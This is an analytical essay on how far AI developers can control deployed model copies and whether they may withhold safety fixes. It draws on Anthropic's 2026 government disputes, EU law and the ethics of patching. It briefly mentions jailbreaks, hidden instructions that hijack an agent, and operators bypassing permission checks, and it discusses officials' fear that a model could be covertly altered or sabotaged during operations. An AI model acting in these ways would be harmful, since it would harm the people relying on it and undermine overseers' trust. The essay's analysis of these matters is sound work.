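A developer that distrusted such an account could withhold the latest fix by keeping an old version of the model running for that one user. But the developer would have to pay to run it, and a user it distrusted would be using a model with weaker safeguards on the developer's own machines. Closing the account is cheaper and safer. Developers often keep older models available for some months so that customers can test a new one before they switch, and customers who stay on the old model miss the improvements. But the developer can retire the old model whenever it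 likes.

Closing an account also avoids Schneier's objection to refusing patches, because it leaves no unpatched copy running. The user may still switch to a competitor or download an open-weight model, possibly one with worse safeguards, so closing the account probably won't stop a determined criminal.

A wrongly suspended AI customer loses the whole service, whereas copies of Windows that wrongly failed the licence check could still get security updates. Before suspending an account, developers can try milder measures, such as asking for identification or moving the account to a version with stronger safeguards, like those that distinguish Claude Fable from Claude Mythos.

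### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, which ordinary online accounts don't allow. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a Commerce Department export control order told the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that it had to disable both models for all customers "to ensure compliance".

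The difficulty was probably that accounts don't normally record citizenship. An email address, a payment card and a connection give some idea of where a person is, but the order applied to nationality. Judged by location, a French engineer in Texas would seem to be allowed to use the model and an American in Paris would seem to be barred. Company contracts add to the difficulty, because one contract can cover thousands of employees whom the developer knows only through their employer.

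Even a very good check might not have been enough. Suppose a service has a million users, 400,000 of whom are foreign nationals. A check that correctly identifies 99 percent of the foreign nationals would leave 4,000 with access, and each one's access would breach the order. Microsoft could tolerate a check that missed many pirated copies, because each miss cost it at most a sale. With more time, Anthropic could presumably have asked people for passports and readmitted the Americans gradually. A developer that may have to distinguish between its users therefore needs to collect the evidence in advance, which would reduce everyone's privacy to some extent.

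The episode may be weaker evidence about identity checks than it appears. Transformer argued that the government wanted to block the model for everyone and used export controls to do it, knowing that Anthropic could comply only by revoking all access. If Transformer was right, a perfect list of American users would not have satisfied the government. An official had told Axios that the administration first tried to persuade the company to pause the release. The official also wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could happen within weeks. The immediate cause was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

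The shutdown did not end the Fable line. By September, Anthropic was releasing a successor, Fable 5.1, for general use.

The order is much better evidence of how completely a developer can suspend a hosted model. Anthropic could cut off people whose identity and country it had never checked, because they all depended on a service it ran. The same order would have had little effect on weights that customers already had on their own machines.

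### Licensed copies on a customer's machines

Some customers run a model on their own hardware, often to avoid sending confidential material to anyone else. The developer supplies the weights, sometimes inside a sealed package, and the customer's staff install any updates. This arrangement is the closest match to licensed Windows because the developer knows who the customer is and can refuse to supply a new version, which the customer can't easily get elsewhere.

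How much a developer can see after delivery depends on the contract and the software. A developer that only hands over a file may see nothing. If it designs the package to contact its server for permission to run, it can also stop the copy. BigScience claimed in its licence a right to restrict use remotely, but without such a mechanism that right has no practical effect on a downloaded copy, as BigCode admitted about its own model.

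A permission check has to allow for failures. Microsoft let every copy of Windows pass when its servers were down. An operator could exploit a rule like that by blocking the connection to imitate an outage, so a developer that wants real control can't let a copy run indefinitely without a response from the server. A common compromise is to grant permission that expires.

Suppose each permission lasts T days and the copy asks for a new one every r days. When the developer stops issuing them, the copy's latest permission is somewhere between new and r days old, so the copy keeps running for between

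T − r and T days.

With T = 30 and r = 7, a copy that the developer wants to stop will run for another 23 to 30 days, and an honest customer's copy will keep running for at least 23 days if the server fails. With T = 2 and r = 1, the developer can stop a copy within two days, but a server failure of little more than a day could start shutting down paying customers' copies. Microsoft's fault in 2007 lasted nearly 20 hours, which would have used up most of that margin.

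Choosing T, the length of a permission, is harder when the customer is a clinic. If its model stops because of a faulty server or an unpaid invoice, staff may suddenly have to sort referral letters by hand. A short permission gives the developer more control over a dangerous copy, but it also makes the developer's mistakes more dangerous for everyone else.

The operator also controls the hardware, so a skilled one might get around a model's permission check, as Windows pirates got around Microsoft's, or copy the weights out of the package. Special hardware can make that harder. Still, the check works best on customers who would have stopped if asked by letter, and a developer shouldn't count on it against the fraud group.

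### Copies on isolated government networks

A developer can know exactly who is running its model and still be unable to see what happens to it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep some systems closed to outsiders, including the companies that supply them. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) led two federal courts to examine how much control a developer has over a model inside such a system.

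According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version Anthropic made for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks the AI carries out without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

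On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, then declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier on security grounds. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the reasons in a memorandum. He feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had assured the Department that Anthropic did not object.

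Anthropic answered in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, that once the Department has put Claude into a classified system, the company has "no visibility into how it is used". The brief says Anthropic also has no "back door or remote kill switch", and no other way to reach the model to switch it off or change what it does.

The lawyers wrote that once a model is in use, Anthropic "cannot push undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to it. Elsewhere in the brief, they said that the company could not push changes at all. Both statements can be true if every change has to go through the Department. The lawyers were describing the position "under existing arrangements", so a future contract could give Anthropic more access.

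The California court's account of how updates work supports this reading. Microsoft can patch Windows, but to update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one and hand it to the Department or one of its main contractors. Cloud companies and the Department test the new model with prompts that imitate real work, compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers, and decide whether to use it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

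Anthropic also can't monitor the model afterwards. Claude Gov includes a safeguard that gives prompts a risk score, but the safeguard can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the Department's prompts. Its two prohibitions were only contractual promises, which it had no technical means of enforcing.

Restrictions that Anthropic trains into a model are different, because they go wherever the weights go. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make the model usable for public health work. A developer therefore has a good deal of influence over a copy it can't reach, but must use that influence before delivery.

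Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it controlled Claude, but the Department, which had the systems and a strong motive to find a back door, produced no evidence of one. Michael later submitted a declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect a model after delivery. The company's lawyers replied that its security-cleared engineers could work on a deployed model only if the Department gave them access and supervised them. By August the government had retreated from the back-door claim and was relying mainly on its lack of trust in the company.

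On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the company "undisputedly lacks any such access" and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising the Department's views on AI.

### Control over the next version

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result a month later, in a parallel case about a separate designation under a different law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the Department's decision to exclude Claude.

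Part of the difference comes from the wording of the laws. The law before Judge Lin concerned an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covered the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails to work. CCIA, a technology industry group, had supported Anthropic in court. Its analysis, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), explained that the majority required no bad motive, only that Anthropic decided what Claude would and wouldn't do.

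The majority also considered future versions of Claude, beyond the copy already in use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security work, as reported by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered the company's point about kill switches by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department could not use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May, saying that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

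The two rulings are largely consistent on the technical facts. Anthropic can't change a copy it has delivered, but it decides what the next one will be like. Judge Lin noted that the Department tests every new version and that the government had not explained why testing would fail to reveal a hidden bias. This is a good answer to the fear of secret sabotage but not to the fear of dependence, because a department that rejects a new version must keep the old one or find another supplier.

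Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic's lawyers had similarly argued in their brief that a real saboteur would have accepted the Department's terms quietly.

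The Washington ruling stands for now. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin's decision covers only the other designation, so it doesn't restore Claude to the Department's supply chain.

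A developer in Anthropic's position can put pressure on an isolated customer only by refusing to supply the next model. That pressure can be considerable, since the customer misses both performance and safety improvements, but it may work only once. The Department objected to depending on a supplier that might use its position this way, so it ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

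The dispute also suggests that delivering a safety update could be harder than withholding one. If Anthropic had discovered a serious flaw in Claude Gov in March 2026, it could not have installed a fix itself. It would have had to offer a complete new model to officials who had just called the company hostile, and whose memorandum warned that Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. The officials would have been judging the supplier as much as the update, as Chinese Windows users did when their screens turned black. They might reasonably have tested the new model for weeks while the old one stayed in use.

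### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up nearly all control over who can get them. Operators can download the model from the developer's page, from sites that host copies, or from each other. The developer publishes improvements in the same way, and each operator decides whether to install them. The developer may see how many times people have downloaded a file, but a single download can end up on a thousand machines or none.

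For many of these models, "unauthorised" means very little. For instance, people Google would never choose as customers can lawfully run Gemma 4. Other licences forbid certain uses, but the developer usually can't tell who is breaking them. It also can't restrict a fix to approved operators for long, because any of them can pass it on.

The developer could withhold an improved version from everybody, but the harmless operators would then go without it too, and the fraud group would lose little if the main improvement was stronger refusal of harmful requests. Volunteers and companies that maintain the serving software would continue to publish their own fixes. The developer also can't stop the copies already in circulation, which would keep running even if a government ordered the developer to take down the official download page.

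Outsiders can find some unverified deployments by scanning the internet. The scanner sends a short request to large numbers of addresses and records which ones answer like a model server. For example, anyone who can connect to an Ollama server can normally see which version is running and which models are installed. Researchers can check that version against a list of known flaws without logging in.

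Rapid7's survey of exposed Ollama servers counted signs of intrusion, which can appear on fully updated software if the server has no password, so its result doesn't show what share of servers run outdated versions. A count of version numbers could show that share, but only for servers that respond to anyone on the internet. Their owners have overlooked one important setting, so they may well be worse than average at installing updates. A clinic's server behind a firewall wouldn't appear in the scan.

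A developer that finds a server may still have no direct way to reach its operator. The server's internet address usually leads to a hosting company or internet provider, which would have to pass any warning on to its customer. National centres set up to help with such warnings did not visibly speed up the decline of the Conficker worm. A warning about a model server might do better, because its owner is more likely to have installed the software deliberately, but most owners would probably still not respond.

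The developer could go further and replace the model on an exposed server. This is technically easy, since strangers had already loaded models onto many of the servers that Rapid7 examined. But it would mean altering somebody else's computer without permission. A company that had tested the old model could be harmed by an unexpected replacement, and other owners who heard about it would have good reason to block the developer completely.

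### Stolen weights

If someone steals the weights of an unpublished model, the thief decides where the copy runs and what software surrounds it. The developer can't observe the copy unless the thief exposes it, for example by selling access. Even then, the developer would have to identify the model, which it could try to do by sending the service unusual questions and comparing the answers with its own model's. A close match would suggest that the model was stolen, but other developers sometimes train their models on a competitor's answers, which can also produce a close match.

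Withholding updates from a stolen copy of a model takes no effort, because the developer installs its fixes only on its own service. Like the owner of a smuggled H100, the thief can't become a lawful customer through an ordinary purchase, so withholding updates won't convert the thief. It does keep the thief from getting the newer, more capable model.

Supplying a fix is much harder, because the thief has no reason to contact the developer. The developer would have to publish the fix for anyone to take. Publishing a full set of new weights would give everybody the improved model. A small addition of the kind that Arif and colleagues tested would reveal far less, and would be useless to anyone who didn't already have the original weights.

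Publishing a patch usually endangers customers who haven't installed it yet. Here the developer could fix its hosted service first, so publication would mostly expose people running stolen copies. It could also expose lawful customers who run the same weights on their own machines or on an isolated network, because they might still be waiting for tests to finish. The developer would need to give those customers time before publishing anything.

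Some people running stolen copies acquired them innocently, like the clinic in the earlier example, which had bought its server in good faith. A safety fix would help the clinic, but an account on the developer's hosted service would help more, because the developer could then install every later fix. Offering such an account would resemble Microsoft's offer of free replacements to people who had bought counterfeit Windows. Microsoft required them to file a report, and very few Windows users did, so a developer would have to ask for much less paperwork. It would also have to make the offer publicly, since it wouldn't know that the clinic existed.

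## Whether a supplier may refuse a safety fix

A supplier that can withhold a fix may not be entitled to do so. The last premise of the argument for withholding is that the supplier owes an unlicensed operator nothing, and that no duty to other people overrides its right to choose whom it serves. In 2005 Microsoft could treat the decision largely as a matter of conscience and business, because European law had no general rules on the security of software products. It now has such rules, most of which take effect in December 2027.

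### The duty to supply patches

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and is supplied commercially in the EU. Part II of its first annex requires manufacturers to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay, including by providing security updates". Once an update exists, they must send it out without delay and "free of charge", with advice on what users should do. The only exception to free supply is for tailor-made products, where the manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise.

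The annex also requires that "where technically feasible, new security updates shall be provided separately from functionality updates". According to the preamble, this is so that users don't have to install new functions just to get the latest fix. Microsoft's licence check had separated security fixes from new features in much the same way.

Manufacturers have to supply fixes for at least five years, or for as long as they expect people to use the product if that is shorter. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later. A manufacturer that has released a substantially changed version may limit its fixes to that version, provided users of earlier versions can move to it free and without extra costs. Lewis Silkin, a law firm, quotes the European Commission's explanation that extra costs are burdens beyond those of a normal update,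 such as having to buy new hardware. An AI developer couldn't rely on this rule if its new model was too large to run on its customers' machines.

The act came into force on 10 December 2024, but the duty to supply updates starts on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The Commission's July 2026 guidance on the act is not binding and changed no date or obligation, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). CMS, another law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which is €250 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

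A version that a manufacturer first offered before December 2027 comes under the duty to patch only if someone substantially changes it later. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that further downloads of the same version don't count as placing it on the market again. So a version first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the duty however long people keep downloading it.

For newer products, the act would probably stop a supplier from making customers with valid licences wait for fixes, as Broadcom did. Microsoft's charge for Windows 10 patches looks legally safer because the company had already supplied free patches for ten years.

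### Copies without a licence

The act neither excludes unlicensed users nor clearly includes them. A manufacturer's duties concern products it has "placed on the market", meaning supplied in the EU for the first time. A March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* treats a manufacturer of downloadable software as having placed "a virtually infinite number of copies" on the market on the day it first offers a version. On that reading, a pirated copy is one more copy of a version already on the market, and the duty to fix it doesn't depend on who is running it.

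The draft also supports a narrower reading, because under it each copy is a separate product, and new copies come into being when the manufacturer offers the software. Microsoft supplied the copy that someone installs from its own file with a leaked key, but it is harder to argue that Microsoft placed a stranger's counterfeit disc on the market. This distinction would be odd, since the person who bought the disc is often less to blame than the person who used the leaked key. Courts have not had to decide the question because the duty hasn't begun.

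Even if a manufacturer may lawfully refuse unlicensed users, the act's disclosure rule makes refusal more dangerous for everyone else. Once a fix is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and how to remedy it. In justified cases, it may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the patch. Unlicensed users would never get that chance, so their copies would still be vulnerable when attackers could read the description.

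A supplier that refuses could also face claims for damages. Under a separate EU directive on defective products, cited in the act's preamble, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. According to the preamble, a lack of security updates could trigger this liability if it makes a product unsafe and somebody suffers damage. The claimant doesn't have to be the buyer, so an injured patient or neighbour could also claim.

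### Whether the duty reaches AI models

Someone who uses a model through a website or programming interface receives no software. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) confirm that a stand-alone online service is not itself a product under the act. The act does cover a service if the manufacturer's own product needs it to perform one of its functions, for example when a developer sells a phone app that relies on a model the developer hosts.

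It is less clear whether the act covers a model that people download. The act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The draft guidance takes this to mean either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so they don't fit either description well, although the software that runs the model plainly does. A court could still decide that the weights are part of a product because it can't work without them. The draft reasons this way about a network printer, whose drivers are part of the product even though the owner downloads them separately. Orrick notes that later Commission guidance may address the overlap between this act and the EU's AI Act.

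The duty falls more clearly on companies that build models into their own products. According to CMS, a business that puts an AI model into a product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer, whether it uses a commercial service or an open model. If the reseller in the earlier example sold the clinic a server under its own brand, it would have to supply the fixes. It would also have to report any flaw it found in the model's software to whoever maintains that software, and share any fix it had made. This helps the clinic only if the reseller is still in business and can be found.

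Many open-weight models may be exempt from the duty because their developers give them away. The act exempts free and open-source software that its maker doesn't earn money from, provided the source code is public and the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A licence that forbids certain uses, like BigScience's, would probably not qualify. Even a free product counts as commercial under the preamble if people can use it only by letting the supplier process their personal data, unless the processing is solely to improve the software's security or compatibility. A developer that gave away a model but required operators to register and accept monitoring might therefore unintentionally take on the duty to patch it.

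The act covers cybersecurity, and its preamble leaves other safety risks to other laws. For AI systems in the EU's high-risk category, it requires manufacturers to consider outsiders' attempts to change a system's behaviour, including attacks designed to mislead the model. Updates that help a model resist hidden instructions address such attacks, but updates that strengthen its refusals mostly don't, because a fraud group that asks its own model for a convincing letter isn't attacking the model. So the duty mainly covers updates that protect the operator, which are also the only ones a developer could use as leverage.

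### Recalling a model that people have downloaded

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with a model that turns out to be dangerous. The Commission can have independent experts evaluate a general-purpose model, and can request access through a programming interface or to the source code, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

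These powers come from the next article of the act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* as it stood on 27 July 2026. Before the Commission requests measures, its AI Office may hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers suitable measures, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Although the article's term is "request", the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced abilities and has a significant effect on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to things like public health and security. A single clinic's hijacked agent would fall well short of this definition.

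In EU product law, withdrawing a product generally means stopping further supply, while recalling it means trying to get it back from people who already have it. A developer can do both with a hosted model by switching it off, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download and ask other sites to do the same, but it can't withdraw every copy, as Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software Drupal, points out in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es).

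| Copy of the model | Duty to patch under the Cyber Resilience Act | Effect of a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Account on a hosted service | Usually none, since the user receives no software | Ends all use |
| Licensed copy on a customer's machines | Likely for the serving software, unclear for the weights | Depends on the customer, or on a permission that expires |
| Version made only for defence or national security | None | Depends on the government |
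| Open-weight model | None if it is free, open-source and earns its maker nothing; otherwise unclear | Ends official downloads, but existing copies still run |
| Weights stolen from a hosted service | Probably none, since the developer never supplied them | None on the stolen copy |

A recall of copies already in circulation is in practice a public notice. Car makers also depend on owners to respond, but they can usually write to registered owners, while an AI developer may have only a download count. The clinic might well stop using a recalled model if it heard about the notice, especially if the notice came with a safer version. If the developer supplied that version only to approved operators, the clinic would have to choose between shutting down its system and ignoring the recall. Article 93 does not limit safety measures to licensed copies, so the Commission could presumably ask a developer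 to publish a fix for everyone.

A fix for the original model may not work on copies that other people have changed. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), Williams, Schuett and Anderljung note that Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of existing ones. They cite research showing that further training on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. The original developer can't foresee every change. Williams and colleagues expect governments will still need rules requiring original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They think rules for the people who modify models may also be justified where those people can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

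### Licences that may not bind anyone

So far, "unlicensed" has meant that an operator lacks a permission it legally needs. Users of pirated Windows needed permission because Microsoft owned the copyright, but operators of an AI model may not. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) finds it questionable whether developers could enforce their terms under American law.

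A software licence is normally enforceable because of copyright. Running a program involves copying it, copying requires the owner's permission, and the licence gives that permission on certain conditions. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright largely doesn't cover a model's weights or its outputs. Courts could see the weights as purely functional, a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. If the developer has no copyright, it isn't clear that there is anything to license. They compare a developer in that position to a dictionary publisher trying to control how people use a word they looked up.

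A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but somebody who got the weights from a third party may never have agreed to the contract. Federal copyright law may also override state-law contract claims that would create something like a copyright where none exists. Henderson and Lemley think American laws against hacking and breaking digital locks offer only limited help. They also think terms that stop people from building a competing model are even weaker than terms against harmful use.

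They also found that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although some had suspended accounts. They argue that many of the terms should be unenforceable because the terms discourage honest research and restrict competition. They accept that this leaves developers with fewer tools against misuse, and would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit. California has instead relied on private terms, by requiring models to come with certain responsible-use terms.

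If Henderson and Lemley are right, an "unauthorised" copy may be one that the developer merely disapproves of. A thief who broke into the developer's computers has still committed a crime, but the clinic that later bought the weights in good faith may not have broken any law. The developer could still refuse to serve the clinic, since a company doesn't need a copyright to turn someone away. It might even rely on refusal more, because the courts offer it little help. But it could no longer justify the refusal as a penalty for breaking the law. It would be using security fixes to enforce conditions a court might not uphold, which is much harder to defend than refusing updates to a software pirate.

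### What a supplier owes the operator

There seems to be no philosophical literature on withholding patches. Schneier and Seltzer argued about Windows, and Buytaert wrote about responsibility for AI models, but many of the steps in the arguments below are reconstructions of what each side would need to claim.

Seltzer's position rests on the idea that a supplier owes service only to the people it has agreed to serve. A patch is a service like any other, and a pirate has no such agreement, so the supplier doesn't owe the pirate a patch. This argument is fairly convincing when applied to the operator. Even the clinic, which paid in good faith, has a complaint mainly against the reseller.

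But the supplier may owe the patch to the other people an unpatched system could harm. A landlord who owes a squatter no repairs should still fix a gas leak that could blow up the house next door. The squatter benefits too, but the landlord's duty is to the neighbours. For flaws that a worm can exploit, the evidence from Conficker and WannaCry counts heavily against Seltzer's view that deterring piracy mattered more than the danger to other people.

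### Fairness to operators who comply

Licensed users pay for patches through the price of the software. If pirates get the same patches for free, some licensed users may reasonably wonder why they should keep paying. Seltzer had a similar worry about free patches.

But honest customers also benefit when pirates install patches, and a supplier can reward its customers with something other than basic security, as Microsoft did.

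The objection is more serious for an AI developer that asks for oversight instead of money. Suppose 1,000 operators accept monitoring mainly because it entitles them to fixes. The developer then publishes the fixes for everyone, and 300 operators drop out. All 1,000 copies may still be patched, but the developer can no longer see what 300 of them are doing. The public loses the benefit of that oversight, and the 700 who stay have reason to feel foolish. The developer could try to keep all 1,000 by reserving its better models for monitored operators, which would be fair to those who comply without leaving anyone unpatched. That works less well if the old model is good enough for what an operator wants.

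### Whether a fix helps a wrongdoer

It is wrong to knowingly help somebody commit a crime, and some unverified operators are criminals. A fix that protects the fraud group's server from rivals and the police helps the group keep committing fraud. So a developer that supplies the fix seems to share some responsibility for the fraud.

This argument treats a fix published for everybody as though it were help for a particular criminal. Suppose a car maker offers free repairs for faulty brakes. A few of the cars will belong to bank robbers, whose getaways will become safer. Hardly anyone would call the car maker an accomplice, and the repairs also protect pedestrians on the robbers' route. Buytaert reasons similarly that the Drupal project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website merely because it wrote the code the site uses. When Drupal's security team fixes a flaw, it still publishes an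 advisory and tells site owners to upgrade.

A developer's responsibility grows as its help becomes more specific and more useful for the crime. It would be wrong for a developer to answer support questions from a group it knows to be fraudulent, or to give that group a much better model, even one that resists hidden instructions. The objection does not apply to stronger refusals, which make fraud harder for any group that installs them.

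### What a supplier owes bystanders

Schneier's case against refusing a fix starts with people who did nothing wrong. A patient whose records pass through the clinic's model didn't choose the model and can't patch it. Someone who can prevent serious harm to innocent people without giving up much generally ought to do so, and the developer can reduce the patient's risk by supplying a fix it has already made for its customers.

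A developer who refuses a safety fix may share responsibility for the resulting harm, even though the attacker causes it and the operator chose to run an unauthorised copy. Buytaert argues that responsibility should follow control, and that several people may share it when each controlled a different chance to prevent the harm. He doesn't discuss refusing patches, but his principle would make the developer responsible for whether a fix is available and the operator responsible for installing it. The developer wouldn't be responsible if an operator ignored a fix that anyone could download.

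The developer's duty is stronger if it created the flaw. A passer-by who notices a stranger's faulty brakes should perhaps mention them, but the company that made the brakes has to do more. A pedestrian's claim on that company doesn't depend on whether the driver owns the car or stole it. Likewise, if a developer's mistake in serving software puts other people at risk, their claim on the developer doesn't depend on whether the user has a license. Once a fix exists, sharing it costs almost nothing.

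Both parts of this argument are weaker for changes to the model itself. A model that can write a persuasive letter for a fraud group isn't faulty in the way bad brakes are, since honest users want the same ability. If someone else removed the safeguards by retraining the model, that person created much of the danger. The fix may also be expensive to share if it comes only as a complete new model. But if the developer could release a small patch or an advisory instead, it has little excuse for releasing nothing.

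### Using other people's risk as pressure

Refusing a patch puts pressure on an operator because running an unpatched copy is dangerous. Some of that danger falls on other people, who haven't agreed to it and can't end it by buying a licence or registering with the developer. A supplier that refuses patches therefore seems to be using these people's safety to bargain with the operator.

The supplier can reply that the pressure comes from the danger to the operator, and that the danger to bystanders is an unwelcome side effect. Many ethicists accept a distinction of this kind between harm used as a means and harm only foreseen, known as the doctrine of double effect. Even on that view, the good has to be large enough to justify the side effect. The reply is reasonable for a flaw that mostly threatens the operator's own files, but weak for one that lets a worm spread, because so few refused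 operators are likely to comply.

The reply also fails when the operator cares about the people at risk. The clinic wants protection against hidden instructions largely because a hijacked agent could expose its patients' records. If the developer withholds that protection until the clinic registers, the clinic gives in largely because its patients are in danger. The refusal therefore puts more pressure on operators who worry more about other people.
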